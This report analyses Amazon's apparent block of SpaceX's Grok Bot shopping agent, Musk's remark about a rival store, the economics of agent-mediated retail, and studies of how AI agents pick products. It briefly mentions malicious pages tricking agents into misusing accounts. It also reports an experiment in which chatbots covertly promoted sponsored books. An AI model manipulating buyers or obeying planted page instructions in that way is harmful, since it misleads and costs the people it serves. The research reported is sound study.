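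Anadolu Ajansı refers to "users" without naming them or estimating their number. It may have found several people with the same problem or simply described the screenshot that was already circulating. Cailian Press was more careful about sourcing, attributing the claim of a block to feedback from users, but its report has other weaknesses. It says Amazon sued over Google's and OpenAI's assistants, whereas 凤凰网 describes only blocking, including entries in Amazon's robots.txt file. It also credits Spotify, the music service, with welcoming AI agents to all its online stores, apparently meaning the e-commerce company Shopify.

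Musk's replies are slight further evidence that Amazon is blocking Grok Bot. His company runs the cloud computers that Grok Bot works from, so it is well placed to know whether Amazon is refusing them, and he treated the refusal as real when he told a customer to shop elsewhere. But he was answering a screenshot within hours, perhaps without asking anyone to look into it, and neither he nor SpaceX is reported to have published any figures on failed orders.

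Only Amazon could say what it had decided, and the October coverage contains no comment from it about Grok Bot. Reporters who gave Amazon's side used its earlier statements about Muse or its general position on outside agents. 凤凰网, for example, quotes Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson repeating the company's view that shopping apps should respect a store's decision on whether to take part. That position would justify blocking Grok Bot, but it doesn't confirm that Amazon had done so. Sakshi Post and Mullick likewise relied on Amazon's complaints about Muse.

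It is also unclear whether Amazon made any decision about Grok Bot in particular. The message, as reported, does not name an agent. Amazon had been building tools to detect AI shoppers since 2025, and a filter made for Comet or Muse might also catch Grok Bot, especially since Muse and Grok Bot both work from cloud machines. A general filter would not be an attack on SpaceX, and that affects how to read Musk's reply and much of the coverage, which presented the block as the start of a fight between Amazon and Musk.

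Reports differ on how far the block went. @thecsguy and most news outlets wrote that Amazon was preventing orders, but according to the account of the screenshot, the bot lost access to the whole site. These could both be true of different sessions, since a store can let an agent browse until it reaches the checkout, then block it permanently after recognizing it. According to 凤凰网, Muse also had trouble with both browsing and buying after the September block.

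Amazon probably refused at least some Grok Bot sessions in mid-October. The message fits Amazon's terms and its treatment of Muse a few weeks earlier, and no one involved is reported to have denied it. The evidence does not show that Amazon stopped every Grok Bot user, or how many orders failed. On October 22, Duprey was still attributing the report of the block to what "a user said," and Amazon does not appear to have publicly confirmed, changed or lifted the block since. If a customer's bot gets through to checkout today, the customer cannot tell whether Amazon has lifted the block or failed to recognize the bot.

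### How the headlines changed the post

Many headlines made the story sound more certain by reporting the block as a fact and suggesting that Musk was closer to opening a store than he had said.

The Anadolu Ajansı headline, which reads roughly "Elon Musk raised the idea of starting a venture to rival Amazon" in English, stays close to the post. Mullick's headline uses "hints at launching," which suggests that Musk has something in mind and is revealing a little of it, but the post is equally consistent with his having nothing in mind.

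The full headline of *Amazon, Grok Bot’u engelledi*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, includes the claim that Musk "may set up" a rival shopping platform. Musk wrote "maybe we should," which is a tentative opinion about whether a rival would be a good idea. "May set up" is also uncertain, but it is a prediction about what he might do, and people often agree that something should be done without intending to do it themselves.

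Cailian Press's headline says Musk quickly responded that "we should" make a competing shopping site, but it omits his "perhaps," which the article includes. The headline also states as fact that Amazon has banned Grok Bot, while the article attributes this to users.

The suggested name also appeared in headlines. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language Indian news outlet, asked in its headline whether an online store called X Shop is on its way. Anyone who saw only that question would reasonably assume that Musk or his company had announced one. Sakshi Post explains that the name came from a discussion on X and does not refer to a confirmed product. Yet the page's search keywords include "X Shop launch date" and "Elon Musk business announcements," so it is set up to attract people looking for a launch that, according to its own text, Musk has not announced.

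Other headlines dramatized Musk's remark. Becker (2026) presented a single tentative sentence as a heavy blow in *Elon Musk Drops Bomb on Amazon*. Duprey asked in a headline whether Musk was about to create the next Amazon and urged readers not to rule it out, but conceded in the article that the remark might not be serious.

The first report at 24/7 Wall St., which also published Duprey's piece, used the phrase "Floats an Amazon rival" in its headline, which is a reasonable description of the post. The text was bolder. It said Musk was treating the block as an opening for an X storefront, and took more than 2,600 likes as a sign that the comment was "more than a passing thought." Likes don't show whether Musk meant the comment, since a joke at Amazon's expense could easily have collected as many.

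Neither @thecsguy's post nor Musk's reply mentions Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, but several reports also presented the exchange as part of Musk's rivalry with him. Cailian Press opened with a new conflict between the two men, and Mullick devoted a section to their history. They do compete in rockets, through SpaceX and Bezos's company Blue Origin, and Amazon is building a satellite internet network to rival SpaceX's Starlink.

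## Could Musk build a rival to Amazon? Assessments from October to December 2026

On October 8, a week before the first reports about Grok Bot, Paul Graham called Amazon's ban on AI agents "the first opportunity I've seen since Amazon was founded" for a startup to compete with it. Webindia123's *Paul Graham says Amazons AI agent restrictions could open door* (2026) reproduces his posts. He expects shopping to become one of the main uses of AI agents and thinks people will not want Amazon to supply the agent. If he is right on both points, Amazon is refusing customers whom another store could win. He applied the same argument to every business that bans agents, because a ban suggests that customers want to use them.

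His prediction that people will not want Amazon's own agent is open to doubt. Duprey reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that more than 350 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the past year, and that its American users spend over 40% more per order than other customers. Neither figure proves that shoppers would choose it over an independent agent, because the count may include people who asked it a single question, and shoppers may use it mostly for expensive purchases. Still, a very large number of people were willing to try the store's own assistant.

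The opportunity could also close quickly. Amazon can lift its ban at any time, and it would have most reason to do so once a rival started winning customers. The rival would then need another advantage, such as lower prices or faster delivery. Customers who want to shop through an agent also don't have to wait for a new store, because some large retailers already accept agents.

Graham was writing about startups, which Y Combinator funds, and his reported posts do not mention Musk. SpaceX could afford to lose money on a store for much longer than a startup, but it has many other uses for its money and computers.

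### Musk's motive and means

On the day of Musk's post, 24/7 Wall St. argued that if Amazon was stopping Grok's agents at checkout, the company behind them had a clear incentive to build its own store. A week later, Duprey wrote that SpaceX also had the means. He cited its $100 billion in cash, AI business and satellite internet service, as well as Musk's history of starting ventures to get around obstacles.

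Musk has started companies in response to his own frustrations, but he has not followed through on every business he has announced. He founded SpaceX in 2002 after failing to buy rockets in Russia at a price he would accept. In December 2016 he complained on Twitter about traffic and wrote that he would build a tunnel boring machine, and he then started a tunneling business, the Boring Company. In May 2018 he wrote that he was starting a candy company, but none appeared. His post about Amazon was more tentative than either of those posts.

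Duprey took the $100 billion figure from SpaceX's results for the second quarter of 2026. SpaceX had said the money gave it room to invest in its Starship rocket, Starlink satellites and computing for AI, but did not mention retail. In the third quarter, SpaceX made $19.6 billion in capital investments, including $16.4 billion in AI, according to Osmonbekov. At that rate, the $100 billion would last about five quarters if the business brought in no money.

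However, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX made an operating profit in the third quarter and that its AI revenue overtook Starlink's. The AI division took in $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier, and turned a $1.7 billion operating loss into a $431 million profit. Much of that growth came from renting data center capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX could therefore pay for a trial store, and perhaps for several years of losses, but renting out data centers has done little to prepare it for running a store.

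The skeptical assessments are short and come from unnamed sources. Experts cited by Anadolu Ajansı thought that a shopping platform backed by Musk's companies could compete with Amazon, but that a workable alternative would take more than an AI interface. Analysts in International Business Times' *Elon Musk Floats Amazon Rival After Grok Bots Get Blocked* (2026) said Musk would have to sign up merchants, build warehouses and delivery networks, and persuade shoppers to change old habits. The article adds that his resources are already spread across several large companies.

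None of the published assessments comes from a named retail analyst. Graham invests in startups, Duprey writes about stocks, and the two news outlets do not identify their experts. The practical objections are still sensible, but nobody in this coverage estimates what a store would cost or how long it would take to build.

### Three kinds of competitor

How hard the project would be depends on whether Musk meant a retailer, a marketplace or an agent that buys from existing stores. Amazon is both a retailer and a marketplace, and it stores and delivers goods for many of its merchants.

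| | Retailer with its own stock | Marketplace for other sellers | Agent that buys from independent stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Buys stock in advance and bears the loss if it does not sell | Recruits merchants, who bring their own stock | Uses the stores' stock, as long as they let the agent in |
| Delivery | Runs warehouses and hires or owns the delivery service | Merchants ship, or pay the marketplace to do it | Each store ships its own orders |
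| Returns | Takes goods back and refunds the customer | Sets the rules and settles disputes | Each store applies its own policy, and the agent keeps track |
| Payments | Charges the customer | Charges the customer and pays the merchant | Pays each store with the customer's card or wallet |
| Fraud control | Watches for stolen cards and false refund claims | Must also catch fake sellers and counterfeits | Must avoid fake stores and prove that the customer approved the purchase |

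A retailer with its own stock would be the slowest and most expensive of these to build. To deliver a filter for a particular water jug quickly, the store has to buy the filter before anyone orders it and keep it in a warehouse near the customer. Amazon does this on an enormous scale. *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000 the year before. Amazon also expects $220 billion of capital spending this year, more than twice SpaceX's cash, although most of the spending is for AI rather than warehouses.

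Musk's companies have few of these things. X already has an online store, but it sells only X and xAI clothing and merchandise, as International Business Times notes. SpaceX ships Starlink equipment to customers, a small range of its own products. Tesla may one day help with delivery. Molla's *Musk wants Tesla's Optimus to get in and out of the Cybercab* describes a report by The Information that Musk wants Tesla's humanoid robot to deliver packages from the company's driverless taxi. Tesla had not begun producing either machine at the time of that report. Tesla is also a separate company with its own shareholders, so SpaceX could not simply take over its robots.

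A partner could supply the warehouses instead. Grok powers the shopping assistant of Gopuff, which delivers groceries and household goods from its own warehouses in as little as 15 minutes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI and Gopuff help you shop for more stuff* (2026). The assistant predicts when a customer is running low on items such as coffee or paper towels. SpaceX already works with a retailer that holds stock, though only as its AI supplier. Gopuff says SpaceX cannot train Grok on Gopuff customers' data, which limits what SpaceX could learn from the deal about selling goods itself.

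With a marketplace, Musk would not have to buy inventory, but he would have to attract merchants and shoppers at the same time, because neither group has much reason to come without the other. X could show merchants' products to a large audience, and Grok Bot could bring customers who have already asked it to buy something. Earlier shopping features did not make X, then called Twitter, an important place to shop. It began testing a "buy" button in 2014 and dropped it in 2017. In 2022, before Musk bought the company, it introduced Twitter Shops, which let each merchant display up to 50 products but sent customers to the merchant's own website to pay.

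X has made more progress with payments. Euronews' *Elon Musk's X adds banking service in 'everything app' push* (2026) reported that X added a banking service in July 2026 as part of Musk's plan for an "everything app." Its payment service, X Money, began a limited American rollout on August 7, according to Mitchell's *X Money Launches in the US* (2026). Paying subscribers were the first to get it, with a wallet, transfers between users and a Visa debit card. In late October the service was still limited to selected American users, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says X Plans $1 Payments Through a Long Press on Like* (2026).

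Completed transfers through X Money cannot be reversed. That is fine for repaying a friend, but a marketplace must be able to refund customers whose items arrive broken or never arrive. X would need a separate system for purchases, probably one that holds the payment until delivery. It would also have to verify sellers, which is different work from policing posts and accounts.

Fast delivery is difficult for a marketplace too, since each merchant ships from a different place. The X user who proposed an X Shop later suggested the name "Grokazon" and hoped that an X subscription would include fast delivery, according to 新智元's *马斯克：也许该给亚马逊添个对手，网友连名字都起好了* (2026). Amazon offers much the same with Prime. To match Prime, X would have to store merchants' goods near customers or pay someone else to do so, and it would still bear much of the cost of being a retailer.

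A marketplace designed for agents might also earn less per sale than Amazon does. In *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) argues that Amazon and United Airlines block shopping agents at checkout because they make money from advertising and extras such as seat upgrades, insurance and warranties. He puts this income at 12% to 20% of revenue and 100% to 127% of operating profit. An agent told to buy one water filter will probably ignore the ads and decline the warranty.

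Amazon's latest results support him at least on advertising. The company sold $19.64 billion of advertising in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Its North American and international businesses, which exclude the cloud, had a combined operating income of $10.3 billion that quarter, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Although advertising costs money to sell and some of it runs outside the store, for example on Amazon's video service, Amazon's retail business might make little or no profit without it. A rival with few human visitors would have to raise that money through commissions, membership fees or higher prices.

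An agent that buys from independent stores would need the least new investment, and SpaceX already has one, Grok Bot. Musk's first advice, to have the bot shop elsewhere, was close to this. SpaceX could add a list of stores that accept the bot, a single order history and one place to arrange returns. It would also need written refund rules for the bot's mistakes.

This kind of service would still depend on other companies. Grok Bot could not get a product that only Amazon sells, and it could not guarantee a delivery date unless the store did. Any store could block it, as Amazon apparently has. Amazon would lose a sale whenever the bot bought something elsewhere that the customer would otherwise have ordered from Amazon, though some people would not call the service a competitor because SpaceX would own no store.

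### How much business Grok Bot could move

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts on October 20 that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users earlier that month, twice as many as in September, according to Osmonbekov. If all of them moved $3,000 of purchases a year from Amazon to a new store, the total would be $2.4 billion.

Amazon's net sales in the third quarter were $201.94 billion, including $45.98 billion from cloud computing. Multiplying the remaining $155.96 billion by four gives about $624 billion a year, so the purchases that moved would equal about 0.4% of Amazon's revenue outside the cloud. Second-quarter sales of $200.61 billion, including $42.23 billion from the cloud, give the same percentage. This method is rough because Amazon sells more over the holidays, and it expects total sales of $240 billion to $247 billion in the fourth quarter.

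The 0.4% also compares the $2.4 billion that customers would spend with Amazon's revenue, which leaves out much of what its customers spend. When another merchant sells a $40 filter through Amazon, Amazon counts only its fees as revenue. Its non-cloud revenue also includes advertising and Prime subscriptions, which are not purchases of goods. Total spending by Amazon's shoppers is probably still higher than this revenue, which would put the share that moved below 0.4%.

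If Musk's store were a marketplace charging merchants a 10% commission, $2.4 billion of purchases would bring in $240 million a year, before the cost of payments, fraud and customer service. SpaceX's AI division currently earns revenue at a rate of about $30 billion a year, so the commissions would add less than 1% to that.

The assumption that every user would move $3,000 is generous. Shotwell said businesses were the fastest-growing group of Grok Bot customers and were using it for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* described the launch as part of SpaceX's push into business software and gave a starting price of $120 a month. A bot that updates a company's sales records may never buy anything. But people who could afford the early prices may spend more than $3,000 a year online, and the number of users was growing fast.

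If each person moved $3,000 of purchases, about 10.4 million people would have to take part to shift the equivalent of 5% of Amazon's non-cloud revenue. That is 13 times Grok Bot's reported number of users, but Muse attracted 10 million users in about six weeks. A store open to every agent might reach Muse's users too, which a store built only for Grok Bot could not do. However, admitting Muse would help one of SpaceX's main competitors in AI.

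Losing $2.4 billion a year in sales would barely affect Amazon. The purchases in the example come to $600 million a quarter, while Amazon's non-cloud sales in the third quarter were about $8.8 billion higher than a year earlier. Amazon (2026) also reported an operating margin of 13.9% for the quarter, its highest ever. These results don't show that blocking agents is harmless, because the Muse block began only ten days before the quarter ended and the cloud business earned most of the profit. But the profits would help Amazon if it chose to cut prices to compete with a new rival.

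### The cost of serving Grok Bot

The same growth that makes a store look more plausible also raises SpaceX's costs. On November 1, an X user asked Musk to reset a Grok Bot allowance that had run out four days early. Musk replied that the cost of serving the bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue," as Osmonbekov reports. He gave no figures and did not explain the past tense, which may mean that SpaceX had already cut the cost or tightened the allowance.

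An agent costs more to run than a chatbot because it works through many steps that each use computing power. A user who has Grok Bot search ten stores to save a few dollars on a filter may raise SpaceX's costs without paying more, at least until the user's allowance runs out. SpaceX could cover the difference with a commission on purchases, but it would then have a reason to make the bot favor stores that pay one.

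Costs may fall. Meta has the same problem with Muse, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects to make the company's computing ten times more efficient within a year. A store designed for agents could also cut costs by taking an order through a programming interface in one or two requests, so the bot would not have to read pages and click through a checkout. That saving is a better reason for SpaceX to want such a store than Amazon's block, although SpaceX could get the same saving from a partner's store.

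Musk told analysts that SpaceX aims to divide its computing capacity equally between its own AI products and outside customers, who were asking for more. He thought that next year, new computing equipment might pay for itself in six months. He also said Grok Bot might end up using most of the AI division's computing power. If it does, every shopping trip it makes will use capacity that SpaceX could have rented out.

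SpaceX also does business with Amazon. Since August it has offered Grok 4.6 through Bedrock, the Amazon cloud service that gives developers access to AI models from many companies (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 lands on Amazon Bedrock, putting xAI inside AWS's AI storefront*, 2026). The arrangement gives SpaceX access to Amazon's business customers and gives Amazon another model to sell them. It would not prevent Musk from opening a store, since Netflix has long used Amazon's cloud while competing with its video service. But SpaceX could lose that access if the dispute spread beyond shopping.

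### No announced plan by early December

On November 21, more than a month after Musk's post, International Business Times reported that he had announced no company, product, launch date or formal plan to enter online retail. 新智元, writing the same day, had not seen a concrete plan either. Both articles revisited the October 15 post, which was circulating again, so they are not evidence that Musk had returned to the idea.

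Coverage through early December mentions no hiring, company filing or product for a store. This is weaker evidence against a store than a denial from SpaceX would be, because a company can recruit staff or talk to merchants privately for months, and the reporters do not describe searching job advertisements or corporate records. But a retailer or a large marketplace would eventually need warehouses, merchants or both, which are hard to arrange in secret.

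Musk has continued to promote Grok Bot for shopping. On November 1, the same day he complained about the cost of serving it, he said it could now research and buy gifts for its users.

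## Who decides whether an agent may shop: the terms stores set in 2026

Grok Bot can shop only at existing stores that allow it until Musk or someone else opens a store built for agents. By December 2026, Amazon was refusing Muse while discussing terms with Meta, Walmart was welcoming Muse, and Shopify had opened its merchants' checkouts to agents that work inside a shopper's browser.

### What Amazon stands to lose

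*Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon sold $78.0 billion of advertising in the twelve months to September, and that ads brought in 9.7% of its net sales in the third quarter. Only part of this income depends on people browsing the store, and Amazon does not publish how much comes from ads shown elsewhere.

Amazon's ad sales growth, excluding currency changes, fell from 26% in the second quarter to 12% in the third. Amazon attributes the drop mostly to moving Prime Day, its summer sale, from July to June in most large countries. Chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts that outside agents were not the cause. The dates support him, since Muse came out only in September, the last month of the quarter. As long as Amazon keeps agents out, later figures cannot show what letting them in would cost.

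Herrera (2026) reported on November 25, in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, that Amazon's executives also fear agents will weaken the company's ties with its customers. Amazon learns what people considered when they shop for themselves, and can suggest something else. If an agent shops for them, Amazon still gets the order and the address, but the agent's maker knows which other stores the agent looked at and can send the next order to one of them.

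A store can lose track of how customers found it even when an AI only gives advice. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. Among shoppers who had not visited the store in the past week, 2.07% opened a product's page within a day of an answer that named that specific product there, compared with 0.02% for the same people in earlier weeks. Yet 89% of all visits after a recommendation carried no sign of the assistant. More than half followed a web search, so the store would have credited the search engine.

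These visitors viewed two or more products in 31.4% of these visits, against 26.2% of their other visits. The study was observational and had no data on purchases, so it does not show that the assistants raised sales. But it suggests that a chatbot that sends people to Amazon leaves most of Amazon's business intact, since those people still see the ads and look at other products. An agent that completes the purchase removes that browsing. Advertising can't be Amazon's only concern, though, because it has also requested that the software behind ChatGPT's live answers stay off its site.

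### Alexa for Shopping and the 50% figure

Amazon would like customers who delegate their shopping to use its own assistant. Jassy expects to work with outside agents, but *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that Alexa for Shopping will be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon." He argues that the assistant already has a record of customers' past purchases, addresses and payment details.

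On October 29 Jassy said that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in a year, up from his earlier figure of 350 million, and that its American users spent 50% more per order, up from 40%. Amazon introduced the assistant only in May, so the twelve-month count probably includes people who used its predecessor, Rufus. It may also include people who weren't looking for an assistant. Customers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but Alexa for Shopping answers some queries in the ordinary search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

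People may save the assistant for expensive purchases, but those who use it may also have been keener shoppers from the start. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, found large differences in activity among 31 million users of Ctrip, a Chinese travel platform. Over about two months, those who had tried its assistant spent 797 minutes logged in and made 150 searches, compared with 355 minutes and 67 searches for the rest. The researchers warn against attributing these differences to the assistant, partly because heavy users come across it more often.

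Jassy's figure is good evidence that Alexa for Shopping reaches valuable customers, which is reason enough for Amazon to want to keep them using it. But the figure, as reported, does not come from a randomized test, so it doesn't show whether the assistant makes people spend more. Amazon could find out by offering the assistant to a random group of customers and comparing their spending with everyone else's.

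### How agents choose products

The threat to Amazon's advertising depends partly on whether agents respond to ads. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested this in a mock store with eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. In each trial, an AI model saw eight listings in two rows of four and chose one to buy for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the listings, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They ran about 4,000 trials on each of three models.

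They analyzed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard model in economics. Each listing *j* gets a score *U<sub>j</sub>*, the sum of contributions from its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. The probability that the agent picks it is

P(*j*) = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*U<sub>k</sub>*),

where the sum runs over all eight listings. A feature that adds *b* to a listing's score therefore multiplies its odds by *e<sup>b</sup>*. For GPT-4.1, a "Sponsored" label had a *b* of −0.248, which multiplies the odds by 0.78 and lowers a 10% chance to 8.0%.

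The table shows what happens to a product in the bottom row that starts with a 10% chance. The two rows about position are calculated here from the study's coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
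| Move to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Move to the top row with a "Sponsored" label | 25% | 20% | 11% |

The models were less likely to choose products labeled as ads, but a paid place in the top row still helped. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the benefit of the better position was many times larger than the penalty for the label, while with Gemini the two were nearly equal. An agent that reads Amazon's pages would therefore not necessarily make Amazon's ads worthless. Advertisers might still pay less for them, because an agent may open a dozen listings to buy one filter, and because advertisers pay to win over people who might come back.

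The store also has considerable influence over what agents buy. It awards badges like "Overall Pick," which affected every model's choices more than the "Sponsored" label did. A product's position mattered even when the agent received a plain ranked list through a programming interface, and telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. Sellers can steer agents too. When another AI rewrote one product's description, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, although three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect.

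Agents from different companies made different choices. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models picked it about 25% of the time. An update changed Gemini's preference from the bottom row to the top. These results are from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much sellers can influence a model's choice, over 113,472 trials. They showed a model two nearly identical headphones or coffee machines and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If this took a 20% increase, the sentence was worth $20 on a $100 pair of headphones. Six of the added cues won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset them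 ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The models also favored whichever product they saw first, and the store sets that order. The paper appeared in October 2026, but most of the models it tested are older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

Not all recent evidence shows a strong position effect. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most of the models it tested and more in people. Other biases could matter more once an agent chooses the store as well as the product. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that agents that search the web for themselves favor items from some sources over others. Response speed may also matter. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an experiment, Magentic Marketplace, in which agents tended to take the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the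 advantage of a better product.

The company that runs an assistant may have more influence than any seller. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4% picked one, about the rate expected by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed those books first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to promote them.

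Warning people and labeling the books "Sponsored" lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and few people could tell which books it had promoted. Results were similar for all five models tested, which were among the most advanced at the start of 2026 and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment measured how well an AI persuades people, but an agent that buys on its own would not need to persuade anyone.

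### Refusal, negotiation and open checkout

Amazon's refusal may not be permanent. According to Herrera's November report, Amazon and Meta have met several times to discuss connecting Muse to the store, and the main issues are search results and advertising. They also have to settle how Muse would connect, and both chief executives would probably have to approve a deal. Jassy said that month that Amazon had not ruled out admitting outside agents, but that they would have to offer a "fair exchange of value." He did not say what that would be, but Meta could pay a fee, show Amazon's ads inside Muse, or share information about what customers asked for.

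*Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026) lists Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify among other companies that already welcome Muse as partners. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would work out terms with each store. These agreements are with Meta, so a Grok Bot user can't infer from them whether the same stores would accept an agent from SpaceX.

Shopify, which supplies the software behind many independent online stores, has gone furthest. *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) describes a change Shopify made on September 28. An agent in a shopper's browser could already search a Shopify store and fill a cart. Now it can also read the checkout page, change the delivery address or shipping method, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. The date fits the September announcement that Cailian Press, on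 凤凰网, credited to Spotify.

| Company | Treatment of outside agents | Who decides | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse and apparently Grok Bot, while negotiating with Meta | Amazon | A "fair exchange of value" |
| Walmart and Best Buy | Welcome Muse | Each retailer, with Meta | Terms may differ between partners |
| Shopify | Lets agents in a shopper's browser complete a purchase | Shopify, on behalf of its merchants | The shopper must agree to the order |

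Shopify's merchants can be open to agents without having chosen to be. They did not have to switch on the new checkout tools, and McSaveney found no instructions for switching them off. Manic (2026), in *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*, reports that a default setting also shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day. Amazon and Shopify may therefore both be acting against some merchants' wishes, Amazon by keeping out agents that could bring them orders and Shopify by letting agents in. Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites*, notes that the effect on merchants' power depends on undisclosed terms.

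AI companies are also publishing standards for these purchases. OpenAI announced its Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 together with a checkout inside ChatGPT, and Google has its own Universal Commerce Protocol. These standards give agents, merchants and payment companies a common way to exchange order details. They could also address Amazon's complaint that agents don't identify themselves. But a store that supports a standard can still decide which agents may use it, and Grok Bot can shop by clicking even without a standard.

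### Security, mistakes and consent

Security is Amazon's strongest argument for controlling which agents may shop in its store. If a malicious page tricks an agent into misusing a customer's account, the customer will probably complain to the store, which had no chance to inspect the agent. Customers may also not understand how much access they have given the agent.

Supporters of open access can reply that this justifies conditions rather than a ban. A store could require agents to identify themselves, limit what they may spend and ask the customer to confirm each order, as Shopify does. Amazon's best answer is that conditions only work with agents that follow them, and it says neither Comet nor Muse identified itself. That is a fair complaint against those two products, but Amazon also asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, which goes beyond asking that agents identify themselves. If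 Amazon would still turn away an agent that identified itself and passed a security check, then security would not be its main reason.

Mistakes and returns are a weaker reason for a ban. Agents do make poor choices. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, GPT-4.1 failed about 9% of the time to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products when the price difference was small. Overpaying costs the customer money but makes no extra work for the store, whereas a filter of the wrong size has to be taken back. But people order the wrong size too, and a store could charge for returns or make the agent's maker pay for them. The argument would be much stronger if figures showed that agents' orders are returned more often than other orders.

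The store can also argue from consent. It owns the website, its customers accepted its terms, and it never agreed to deal with SpaceX. But the customer has agreed to let the agent act and is the one paying. A small shop that turns away agents imposes little on its customers, who can easily go elsewhere. Refusal affects customers more at a store where they have a paid membership and years of order history, so the ownership argument is weaker for larger stores.

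### The customer's choice of agent

The main argument for letting customers choose is that an outside agent can search other stores and find the same filter for less, whereas Amazon earns more when the customer stays. Amazon can fairly reply that the companies running outside agents have their own interests. SpaceX or Meta could take commissions and favor the stores that pay them, and the e-book experiment suggests that most users would not notice.

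This reply shows that customers need protection from every company that runs an agent, including Amazon. Customers benefit from being able to switch agents only if they can tell when one is steering them. Independent tests could detect steering, and Buecheler and colleagues have published their materials so that others can run the same test on new models. But customers who learn that one agent is biased can switch only if a store accepts another.

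Better choices by agents would not always lower prices either. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) model three products of differing quality, two sold on a platform and the third available elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers see only the platform's two products and give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. An AI agent considers all three and picks the best for each shopper.

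If the platform sells the high- and middle-quality products, the agent can cause both prices to rise. Shoppers undervalue the difference in quality, which holds prices down, but the agent values it fully. Customers as a group can then pay more even though the agent chooses well for each of them. In other cases both the platform and its customers gain. The model leaves out advertising and assumes that the agent knows each shopper's preferences perfectly, so it cannot predict what would happen at Amazon.

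Critics can also accuse Amazon of a double standard. It promotes Alexa for Shopping in its own store, while its Buy for Me feature sends an agent into other companies' stores to order products for customers. Amazon lists these outside products through a program called Shop Direct. According to Guo and colleagues, the program covers more than 100 million items from over 400,000 merchants, and Buy for Me can order tens of millions of them.

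Amazon could answer that it knows how its own assistant works and takes responsibility for it. This is a good reason to treat Alexa differently on security, but it doesn't explain why Amazon's agent should be free to visit other stores when their agents may not visit Amazon. Amazon can consistently block other agents while sending out its own only if Buy for Me identifies itself to merchants and leaves when they ask, as Amazon says it wants other agents to do.

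### Competition law

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose whom it does business with, even if it dominates its market. The Supreme Court affirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) but left a narrow exception for cases like *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a dominant company ended a profitable arrangement with a rival. Neither Meta nor SpaceX is known to have had an agreement with Amazon about its agent, so the exception would be hard for them to use. They would also have to show that the block harms competition and not just their own users. Their best case would probably be about shopping assistants, where Amazon competes with them and controls access to the largest store.

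The US Federal Trade Commission and a group of states have had an antitrust case against Amazon since September 2023, mainly over how it treats the merchants on its site. They also accused it of filling search results with paid ads and favoring its own products. They sued before the dispute over agents began and did not ask the court to make Amazon allow agents. But if the FTC is right that the ads make Amazon's search worse, an agent that ignores them benefits shoppers.

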